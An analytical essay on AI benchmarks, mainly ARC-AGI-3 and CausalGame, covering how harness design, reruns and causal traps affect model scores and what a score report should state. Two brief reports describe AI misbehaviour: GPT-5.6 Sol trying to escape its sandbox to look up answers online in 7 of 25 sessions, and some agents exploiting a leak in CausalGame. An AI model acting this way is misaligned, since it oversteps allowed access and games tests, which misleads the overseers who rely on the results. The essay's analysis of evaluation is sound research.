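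Part of the gain also comes from the format of the replies. The prompt in these tests told the model to write out its thoughts before each action. Without that instruction, the untrained model's success rate on WebShop was 37.9%, almost twice that of the Sokoban-trained copy with the instruction. A copy trained on Sokoban without the instruction reached 43.8% on WebShop, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 12 when the instruction was included. The untrained model also did much better at Sokoban without the instruction, solving 21.1% of the puzzles. Training seems partly to have taught the model to cope with an awkward format.

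Liu and colleagues tried a lighter intervention, showing the model one solved puzzle before each real-image question. Each example contained an image, a question and the final answer, but no reasoning, and often came from a different kind of task. They tested four Qwen models and repeated the experiment with three random assignments of examples.

Constraint reasoning improved for several of the four models, with an average gain of 4.9 points across all four. Most of this came from Qwen3.5-9B, which rose from 24.3% to 39.9%; the other three gained only about 1.3 points on average. Fine perception got worse for all four models, by 4.9 points on average, and overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A solved example can show a model what kind of answer to give, and an irrelevant one can distract it, so testing whether the games themselves helped would also require examples unrelated to games.

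### From a physics simulator to the olympiad

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* provides evidence of both kinds, and its subject is a science. The April 2026 study found a rank correlation of 0.79 between models' scores on simulator-generated questions and on olympiad mechanics problems, but it doesn't state how many models this figure covers. A high correlation is also more likely here than between games and research, because both sets consist of mechanics questions with definite answers.

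The team then trained five Qwen models on the simulator's questions. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the final answer was within 5% of the simulator's. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Model | Simulator, before | Simulator, after | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8 | 17.4 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
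| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

All five models improved on the olympiad problems, by 4 to 7.5 points, although the abstract gives the range as 5 to 10. The olympiad set has only 77 questions, so each gain amounts to about three to six questions. Since all five models improved, chance is unlikely to explain all the gains.

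Training worked better after the team removed questions that a model could answer correctly through a shortcut, such as treating a sliding block and the wedge beneath it as a single object. The team found these questions, about 15% of the total, by removing or gluing together parts of each scene and checking whether the answer stayed the same. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.2% on the olympiad after training on the remaining questions, but 7.1% when the shortcut questions were left in.

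The training method mattered too. When the team trained the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 200,000 worked solutions from stronger models, its simulator score rose by 2 points but its olympiad score fell by 3.9.

Some of the improvement was probably in general problem-solving rather than physics. After simulator training, the 32-billion-parameter model also scored 4.4 points higher on a set of mathematics problems. Training the smallest model on mathematics alone raised its olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain from simulator training.

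Training also made simulator scores a worse predictor of olympiad scores. After practice, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than an unpractised Qwen3-30B on the simulator (16.3% against 14.8%) but much lower on the olympiad (15.1% against 35.6%). The same can happen with games. After training on Tetris, the model in *lmgame-Bench* scored over five times as high on Tetris but hardly any better on Blocksworld in English. Game scores are therefore a fair basis for comparison only if the models have had similar amounts of practice, and developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this.

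### The missing comparison with research

No published study appears to have compared models' game scores with their performance in research. The nearest is probably an analysis in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, which compared scores on AutumnBench's interactive grid worlds with public scores on four other tests:

| Outside test | Rank correlation with AutumnBench | Models compared |
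|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.89 | 6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.70 | 5 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 0.50 | 3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.26 | 6 |

The researchers expected AutumnBench scores to track programming more closely than mathematics. Programmers, like explorers of a grid world, have to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves, while competition problems require no exploration. General ability alone would not explain such a large difference. But with six models, the margins of error around the correlations of 0.89 and 0.26 overlap widely, and the researchers advise caution. SWE-bench Verified is also a poor measure of real programming work because it has faulty tests and leaked solutions.

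A proper study would need to compare game scores with research outcomes. Scientists could rate the models' work on requests like those in K-Bench without knowing which model produced it, or laboratories could count how many of each model's proposals hold up when tested. All the models should use the same harness, and the games should be new to all of them.

The study would also have to compare models of similar general ability, or adjust for the differences. One way to adjust is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely game scores g and research scores s would agree among models with the same general ability a:

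partial r = (r_gs − r_ga × r_sa) / √((1 − r_ga²)(1 − r_sa²))

Suppose game scores and research scores have a correlation of 0.80, while general ability has a correlation of 0.85 with game scores and 0.90 with research scores. The partial correlation between game and research scores, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.765) / 0.23, or about 0.15. Game scores would seem to predict research performance very well, but they would add almost nothing to the prediction from an ordinary benchmark average.

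The study would need about 30 models to reliably detect a partial correlation of 0.5. There may not be that many leading models of similar ability at any one time, and testing them all on real research would be expensive. It would be more practical to train copies of a single model, some on hidden-rule games and others for the same length of time on mathematics or programming. Scientists could then judge all the copies' research without knowing which training each had received.

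## How much of a score comes from the software around the model

Changing the harness, the software around the model, can alter a score as much as changing the model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden-rule games in one harness and 99.9% in another. If the model lost points in the first harness because it couldn't see its own earlier thoughts, the benchmark, which is meant to measure reasoning, was partly measuring memory handling. A study comparing game scores with research ability would therefore have to run every model in the same harness.

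### What a harness decides in a long game

A language model retains nothing between requests, so before each move the harness sends it the current state and some of the game's history. In Wordle the harness can send the whole history, since six guesses and their marks take up a few lines. But one ARC-AGI-3 frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and a game can last hundreds of moves, so the full history may not fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

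One solution is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages. Another is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The harness can also save the whole record in a file for the model to search.

The harness also determines whether the model's earlier reasoning is kept. Current models write out private reasoning before they act. If the harness deletes it after every move, the model's input on turn 30 still shows that it pressed "left" on turn 12, but not that it did so to test whether the red square was a door.

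Some harnesses also let the model write and run programs. A game with four keys has about a million possible sequences of ten moves, and a program that simulates the game can try them all. In ARC-AGI-3, such a search does not lower the model's score.

### Low scores from a strong model

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of games, which it doesn't publish but must send to the companies' servers during a test. The 25 public games are easier by design. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the semi-private ones. Developers can also study the public games and adjust a harness until it works on them, so a public score is weaker evidence than a semi-private one.

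When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score on its semi-private set was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize read 160 records of their play and attributed the low scores to faulty reasoning. For instance, a model would correctly see what an action did but form a wrong theory of the game from it, or drop a correct hypothesis.

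By July GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.78%. This was still strangely low for a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 42 frames at one character per cell.

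OpenAI changed both settings, so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published no score for either one alone. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, and recommends that people compare models using the settings in its own products. ARC Prize used a plain harness because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, and used the same one for every model to prevent companies from tuning the software to their own. But OpenAI's explanation casts doubt on the earlier diagnosis, since a model that drops a correct hypothesis may have reasoned badly, or the harness may have deleted the reasoning that supported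 it.

### Playing like a physicist

Much higher scores on the public games followed within weeks. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their harness, Schema, has the model write down a game's rules as a program. In an invented game where the player slides a block around a maze, it would work roughly like this:

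1. The model decides what the coloured cells represent, for instance a movable block, some walls and a door.
2. It writes a program that takes the current state and an action, and computes the next state. The first version might move the block four cells to the right whenever the player presses "right".
3. It runs the program on every move recorded so far. If the block once stopped at a wall but the program moves it through, the model has to correct the program.
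4. It uses the program to search for a sequence of moves that brings the block to the door.
5. It plays those moves in the real game. If the result differs from the prediction, it returns to the program, or to its decision about what the cells represent.

Zeng and colleagues compare this to physics because a physicist also has to decide which objects and properties a law is about before working out how they change. Their example is Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the aether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel. Lorentz kept the aether and added rules to explain the result, while Einstein removed it from the description. Similarly, a model whose program keeps failing can add an exception or reconsider what the objects are.

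The comparison is closer for the procedure than for the conditions, because one wrong prediction in these games is enough to show that the program is faulty, while a physicist also has to consider whether the instrument is at fault.

Schema's scores also benefit from second attempts. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it again, and the higher score counted. Sol got a rerun at a higher reasoning setting. Suppose a model scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. If an equally good model replays the game after every 40, the expected score rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85, although neither model has improved. Zeng and colleagues disclose this rule. Reruns can't explain most of the rise from 13%, but the 98.98% score is the combined result of two models, with second attempts at some games.

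### A computer and a notebook

Opus 5 raised the semi-private record to 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In August the developer Jeremy Berman gave the same model a much simpler harness than Schema: Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with one command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far. The Chinese news report *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (新智元, 2026) gives the model's scores on the public games as 96.2% in one attempt and 99.3% with two attempts per game.

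Opus 5 adopted part of Schema's method without being told to build tools. It wrote 269 programs totaling nearly 12,700 lines of code, including software to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators in nine.

NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5 and its own agent system, AVO. NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, and it once worked on that task for seven days without a break. AVO keeps earlier results and reasoning in a persistent memory. A supervisor program detects when the agent seems to be repeating itself without making progress and can suggest another approach. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, or about 265 per game. A harness that kept only the latest 42 frames would have deleted most of a game that long before it ended.

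NVIDIA's announcement describes AVO as raising Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, though NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The 30% is from the semi-private games and the 100% is from the easier public ones, and the reasoning settings were also different.

A fairer comparison is possible for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the same 25 public games in four harnesses:

| Harness | What it provides | Score (%) |
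|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's version | Earlier reasoning, and summaries of old messages | 38.3 |
| Berman's, using OpenAI's Codex | Files and a computer for running programs | 73.7 |
| Schema | A method for modelling the game, and reruns after low scores | 95.4 |

The harnesses differ in several ways, and the reasoning settings also varied, so the differences between rows are only rough estimates of what each feature adds. Still, with better memory alone, Sol scored well below a perfect score. The model also matters. In Berman's setup, with nearly the same harness, Opus 5 beat Sol by 22.5 points and needed about a third as many actions.

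### The same gap on the semi-private games

ARC Prize later tested the effect of memory on the semi-private games itself. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A second one, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores in both on 3 September, with the cost of each run:

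| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. Extra reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again each turn, and does so better when it can think for longer. The lower settings also cost more in the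 standard harness, because Astra needed more moves.

The gap persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, gives these scores but doesn't state which games they are from.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

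In the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points, but with the adapter it leads by only 2.5. This suggests that Gemini learns unfamiliar games nearly as well as Astra when it can keep its own reasoning, although the standard-harness scores alone would make it look much worse.

### Where the extra software did not help

DiG-bench, whose hidden-rule games consist of short lines of text, produced a different result. Battleday and colleagues tested five agent harnesses, which give a model its usual tools for running code and managing files, on the 20 games in the two hardest tiers. For three of these, they had also tested the same model in their basic harness. Kimi K3 did no better in Kimi Code than in the basic harness, and the same was true of Gemini 3.1 Pro in PRO-LONG and Opus 5 in Prime Agent.

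Two of these harnesses have done very well on ARC-AGI-3. Prime Agent with Opus 5 had recently scored 95.5% on the benchmark's public games. PRO-LONG, which stores the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code, won first place for papers in the ARC Prize 2026 competition. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness based on the same idea, and cites a finding that this approach needs about a fifth as many billed tokens as Schema and another specialised harness for similar scores. But managing a long record of grids well did not make these systems better at finding DiG-bench's rules.

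Battleday and colleagues take their results as a sign that existing harnesses add little to a model's ability to discover things. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because the changes that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 were already in place on DiG-bench. Its basic harness keeps the model's reasoning wherever the provider allows it, and its games are short enough that the full history nearly always fits. The harness deleted old steps in only 6.1% of runs, and never for Gemini or Opus 5. The model also doesn't need to write software to read the games' output, which is one line of text.

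The comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Most models played each game once in each harness. If a model had a 25% chance of winning each of the 20 games, luck alone could produce a difference of about five wins between two runs. These were also the hardest games for machines, and only wins counted, so a harness that took a model from no progress to nearly winning would not have improved its result.

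A little evidence comes from tasks closer to science. ARIA (2026), a British research-funding agency, had an AI agent called Albert run simulated experiments, each with a cost, and decide when to stop. ARIA tried four configurations, from direct use of simple tools to setups in which Albert could write its own optimisation code and consult a long-term memory. It calls more complex scaffolding (another word for the harness) "a mixed blessing".

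### Whose ability is it?

The ARC-AGI-3 results can be read as showing that the harness supplies the ability. Schema's designers had already worked out that a player should model the game, test that model against the record and use it to plan. If a language model follows this method only when told to, people have done part of its scientific thinking. Such help may also fail on other games. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report describes a Duke University harness designed around a few public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on bp35, the game with reversible gravity, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

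ARC Prize's competition further supports this reading, because entrants have to work offline with limited computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games despite its name. The entry ran a compressed open model for nine hours on a single graphics card. It stored confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files that remained available after the context window filled up. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. The score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, though few people would infer that the compressed model reasons better than Astra.

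On the other reading, a poor harness hides an ability the model already has. The best evidence for this is the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize describes it as software that keeps reasoning and summarises conversations, with no advice about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, so the adapter is not the source of that reasoning. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter makes the comparison with human players fairer.

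The two readings may be right about different models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games when it kept its reasoning, and it needed tools and a prescribed method to score much higher. In September, GPT-6 Astra needed only to keep its reasoning to get a nearly perfect score on the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Earlier models needed Schema's instructions to do something similar. Some of the ability that harness designers supplied in July seems to have been part of the model by September.

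The standard harness is still useful, because a model that can keep only notes has to judge which observations will matter later, as a scientist does when writing in a laboratory notebook. Perhaps Fable 5.2 leads in this harness because it takes better notes. That skill would be useful in long research projects, but a score that depends on it shouldn't be presented as a pure measure of reasoning. The adapter also has a drawback. Testers can't read the reasoning it preserves, so they will find it harder to tell why a model won or lost.

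### What a report of a score should include

"Opus 5 scores 96%" means little unless readers know which games the model played and whether the people who built the harness had seen those games. They also need to know the model's reasoning setting, how much history it could see, whether it kept its earlier reasoning, and whether it could run code.

A report should also state how many attempts the model had, how the testers chose the score to publish, and who ran the test. Berman's two-attempt figure is 3.1 points higher than his single-attempt figure, and Schema's rule for reruns could have a larger effect on a model with less consistent results. Schema's scores come from its makers, while ARC Prize verified the semi-private scores from March to September.

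Internet access can also affect scores, particularly on public games. Berman had disconnected his models from the internet, but in 7 of 25 sessions GPT-5.6 Sol tried to escape its restricted environment to look for answers online. Opus 5 never did. With a working connection, Sol's score could have included solutions it had found rather than worked out.

The most useful addition is a control in which the same model plays the same games with one feature of the harness removed. ARC Prize's paired scores for Astra come close to this, although the adapter changes two features, the treatment of reasoning and the handling of long conversations. Readers may still see only one of the two scores in such a pair. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score.

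### After a perfect score

With a harness that preserves reasoning, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models. Its score includes efficiency, but a model reaches the maximum for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and reducing actions further earns nothing more. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so most of its further gains in efficiency would not raise its score. Testers could still compare models by raw action counts and the cost of a run.

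The benchmark also remains hard for systems that must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, and that the grand prize of $700,000 is still unclaimed. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the leading models and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The new test will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

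Small changes to existing games can also reveal weaknesses that a perfect score hides. In a test described by Jay (2026) in *清华姚期智团队新作*, a Chinese news report, researchers at Tsinghua University took a level of the game sc25 that requires at least 19 steps and allowed only 18. After eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra concluded that 18 steps were too few, but estimated the minimum at 22. In 12 such tests, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together recognised only five times that the level was impossible, and in four of those they gave the wrong minimum.

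The Tsinghua team designed these tests to demonstrate its own system, and 12 is a small number. In that system, as in Schema, the model writes a game's rules as a program. It then turns them into mathematical statements that a computer can check. Running on Opus 5.5, the system needed two attempts at the altered level to prove that 18 steps were too few and 19 were enough.

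## Whether winning shows that a model has understood the cause

A player can win a game by trial and error without learning why the winning move works. The feedback in ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench is always true, whereas scientists often have to work with data that suggest the wrong cause. In nineteenth-century London, people on higher ground were less likely to die of cholera, and the statistician William Farr concluded that altitude protected them. The real cause was contaminated water, which was more common lower down.

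*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around traps of this kind. The model designs drones and has to find out what determines whether they survive. ICML, a machine-learning conference, selected the paper for a talk in July 2026. The paper's plain-language summary for the conference cites the cholera case as an example of scientists fooled by misleading data.

This is a more specific version of SciDA's criticism of toy problems. A game without misleading data can't test how a model handles such data, and a score that counts only wins can't distinguish a model that found the cause from one that won by luck.

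### How the game produces misleading data

CausalGame runs on a structural causal model, a set of formulas that compute each quantity from its direct causes:

X := f(direct causes of X, U)

U stands for random influences. The sign := means that the formula works in only one direction, unlike a correlation. A storm damages an antenna, so the formula for antenna damage includes the weather, but a player who breaks an antenna by hand doesn't cause a storm. Because Chen and colleagues wrote the formulas, they know why drones fail and can calculate which design should do best.

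The 14 scenarios contain three kinds of trap:

- Selection bias arises when the chance that a case enters the data depends on factors related to both the suspected cause and the outcome. In CausalGame, the player sees damage to individual parts only on drones that survived.
- Measurement error is a difference between recorded and true values. In one scenario, weather readings contain 20% noise in storms and 5% in clear conditions.
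- Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences two recorded ones and makes them look causally related. In the Deployment Zone Trap, which is modelled on the cholera case, the zone determines both a drone's altitude and the strength of electromagnetic interference. Low-flying drones fail more often, so a better engine looks like the solution, but the interference is what destroys them.

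### The Antenna Trap

In the Antenna Trap, the player divides protection among seven parts of a drone, including the engine, wings and antenna. Most of the drones that come back have broken antennas, which makes the antenna look like the obvious part to strengthen.

This is the wrong response, because a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. A storm that breaks the antenna makes the drone harder to detect, which is why drones with broken antennas are common among the survivors.

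The formulas show how protection backfires. If a storm does damage d and the player gives the antenna protection x, its remaining health is

H = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

With a baseline detection risk b, the chance of detection is b + 0.75 × H/50 if the antenna still works and only 0.3b if it doesn't. Suppose d is 60 and b is 10%, both invented values:

| Antenna protection | Health after the storm | Chance of detection |
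|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 25 | 48% |
| 20 | 38 | 67% |

The best choice is to leave the antenna unprotected, which gives a survival rate of about 82%.

Before choosing a final design, the player can test up to 200 drones in at most 10 deployments. In most scenarios it can also read records of earlier flights. The program then sends out 1,000 drones of the final design. The player wins if at least 75% survive, or 55% in the scenario with noisy weather readings. The player also writes a short report explaining its choice.

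In one winning run, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B began by raising antenna protection to 20, and only 6 of 10 drones survived. Its next hypothesis was that the antenna itself was attracting the enemy, so it set antenna protection to 0, and 17 of 20 drones survived. Its final fleet had a survival rate of 82.5%. In a version of the game where the earlier flights already used a nearly ideal design, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash raised antenna protection from 5 to 15, and 9 of 20 drones survived. It then strengthened other parts too. Its final fleet had a survival rate of 53.2%, and it wrote afterwards that it had never questioned whether the antenna was harmful.

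### How 30 agents did

Chen and colleagues tested 30 agents, with three runs per scenario. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, against calculated optima of 78% to 85%. The table compares this result with those of some simple strategies.

| Strategy | Average survival (%) |
|---|---|
| Submit the starting design unchanged | 49.0 |
| Choose protection at random | 52.0 |
| Give every part maximum protection | 52.7 |
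| Run ten random deployments and let a language model analyse them | 57.5 |
| Weakest agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49.5 |
| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 |

Some agents exploited a leak in the test, which Chen and colleagues have since patched.

The gap between 68.0% and the optima exaggerates the agents' failure to find causes, because much of it comes from two scenarios in which conditions change between the trial flights and the final mission. In the noisy-weather scenario, storms fall from 70% of flights to 30%, which reverses the best strategy. A player who doesn't expect such a change can understand the trial flights perfectly and still submit a bad design. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 27% and 31% in these two scenarios and averaged 74.4% in the other twelve, just below the winning threshold.

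Some of the optima also seem too low. In the version of the Antenna Trap with a nearly ideal starting design, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% over three runs. Those runs involved 3,000 final drones, so luck can't explain a result so far above 85%.

More reasoning effort did not consistently improve scores. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at extra-high effort, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. CausalGame scores also correlated weakly with scores on other benchmarks. Only one correlation, with a test of factual knowledge and reliability, reached 0.35.

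Noise probably doesn't explain the weak correlations. The agents' scores correlated at 0.65 with the same models' scores when they submitted a design in a single turn. If the two modes are treated as repeated measurements of one ability, noise would limit the correlation with a perfectly reliable test to about √0.65, or 0.81. CausalGame therefore seems to depend less on general ability than most benchmarks do, though this doesn't establish that it measures causal understanding.

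### Winning without the reason

Three language models graded each run on a 16-point scale, with 11 points for causal reasoning. A run could earn 5 points for identifying the true mechanism, 4 for recognising the misleading correlation, and 2 for a detailed explanation with testable predictions. On each criterion, 5% to 7% of runs earned full credit and 87% to 92% earned no points.

Those figures include losing runs, in which the model hadn't found the mechanism and so could hardly be expected to explain it. In the Antenna Trap, the average score for identifying the mechanism rose from 0.05 out of 1 among the worst designs to 0.42 among the best, so winning there is some evidence of understanding, but far from proof. In the Deployment Zone Trap, only two runs reached the highest level of survival, and neither received any credit for causal reasoning.

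A player could win without understanding the game. The trap is in the damage records, but the player also learns how many trial drones survived. Suppose one design has a true survival rate of 82% and another has 50%. If the player tests each with 20 drones, the better design will have more survivors in about 98% of such comparisons. A player who tries several levels of antenna protection will therefore tend to find the right one without thinking about signals.

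Giving every part maximum protection works even better in the Deployment Zone Trap. This strategy won every time in four of the six main versions, with about 78% survival, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged between 68% and 72% in all six. The strategy presumably succeeds because the shield is one of the parts it protects. Under the game's formulas, a maximum shield removes 75% of the interference even without the filter module, compared with 92.5% for the intended solution of a moderate shield plus the filter.

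A model could also win by remembering a famous story. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald advised against adding armour where returning bombers had the most holes, because planes hit in those places had evidently made it home. A player who applies this advice to the drones will correctly leave the antenna alone, without having discovered that its signals attract the enemy.

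Understanding did have a practical benefit. Chen and colleagues looked at runs in which 75% to 85% of trial drones had survived. The final fleet did 3 points better on average than the trial drones when the agent had met all three causal criteria, and 4.5 points worse when it had not. An agent that picks whichever small batch did best will often pick a lucky one, whereas an agent that knows the mechanism can also use that knowledge to choose.

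### When the model's own theory is wrong

All the models in CausalGame are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested both in November 2026 on a related problem, in which the measurements are sound apart from small random errors but the theory used to interpret them may be wrong.

The agent has to measure how easily heat flows through a plate of unknown material, how much heat the plate stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. It receives the results of one heating experiment, can design up to four more, and has a simulator to fit to the results. In some tasks the simulator lacks a physical effect present in the plate. The plate may contain a glued joint or conduct heat better as it warms up. The fit can still look excellent even though the fitted properties are wrong. The "real" plate is also a simulation, so Weston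 and colleagues know the true values.

For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the truth. If the range runs from l to u and the true value is y, all on a logarithmic scale, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses y)

Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, and a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. A narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent can therefore expect its best score if it reports its uncertainty honestly.

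The table covers the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacked real physics and the agent had no correct alternative. An agent "named the effect" if two language-model judges agreed that it had identified what was missing.

| Model and setting | Ranges containing the truth (%) | Runs that named the effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62 | 35 |
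| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 97 | 92 |

The other six models gave ranges that contained the truth between 20% and 56% of the time at their default settings.

Naming the missing effect and correcting for it were different skills. At its default setting, Opus 5.5 gave ranges that contained the true value only 77% of the time when it named the effect. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it didn't name the effect, because it designed experiments in which the effect hardly mattered. For example, if a plate's conductivity changes with temperature, heating it gently keeps the change small. In one such task, the true value was 0.70. Astra included experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus heated the plate hard every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75.

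Telling models to widen their ranges made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy to three Claude models improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but the share of ranges containing the truth rose by at most 7 percentage points. The models made better estimates but also narrowed their ranges.

Unlike in CausalGame, more reasoning sometimes helped a great deal. Opus 5.5 needed about 13 times as much text to reach 97%. The older and open-weight models that Weston and colleagues tested at higher settings showed no detectable gain. CausalGame's finding about effort may therefore apply only to the models or tasks it used. SciResearch-Eval covers only one physical problem and has no results from human scientists for comparison.

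A test based on prediction alone would have missed these failures. Weston and colleagues also asked the agent to forecast the result of an experiment that used more power and ran longer than any it could try. In every task with missing physics, Astra and the current Claude models gave a forecast range that contained the result, even when the properties they reported were wrong.

### Looking at the reasoning itself

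Researchers can also look for understanding by examining each step of a model's work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents in eight scientific domains, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study covers more than 25,000 runs, and the team examined the reasoning in a sample of them. A language model labelled the steps in each sampled run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, revisions or final commitments, and marked how they were connected.

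| Pattern | Share of records (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a belief | 71 |
| It obtained a result and didn't use it | 68 |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53 |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26 |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7 |

While trying to identify a molecule from its spectra in one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The model wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted that molecule as its answer, attributing the mismatch to simulation errors.

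Such cases are clear failures, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Agents left results unused in 82% of records for routine procedures, which they generally did well, and in 60% for tasks that required hypotheses. In a routine procedure, the agent may not have needed the unused result. The study also gives no matching figures for human scientists, and a chemist's notebook would probably contain many unused results and untested guesses too.

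Another limitation is that the study tested only GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer models may reason quite differently. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the weaker models in SciResearch-Eval, where 39% of its ranges contained the true value.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses can't fix these faults. In their statistical model, a language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. But they compared two simple harnesses that differ mainly in how the model requests its tools, so the result is weak evidence about harnesses that preserve a model's earlier reasoning or give it a better memory. They also tried adding partial records of earlier successful runs to the conversation. One or two steps from a record helped with routine work, but in the harder domains models improved only when the record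 was nearly complete.

### Can anyone grade an explanation?

If a win doesn't prove understanding, a benchmark can grade the explanation as well, but graders also make mistakes. In one of the CausalGame runs that Chen and colleagues published, the judge gave zero for all three causal criteria, and its stated reason for two of them was that it hadn't received the document describing the true mechanism. It is unclear how many other runs had this problem. The three judges also agreed less on the causal criteria (0.61 to 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement) than on the others (0.85 to 0.89). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of zeros, which makes the statistic less stable.

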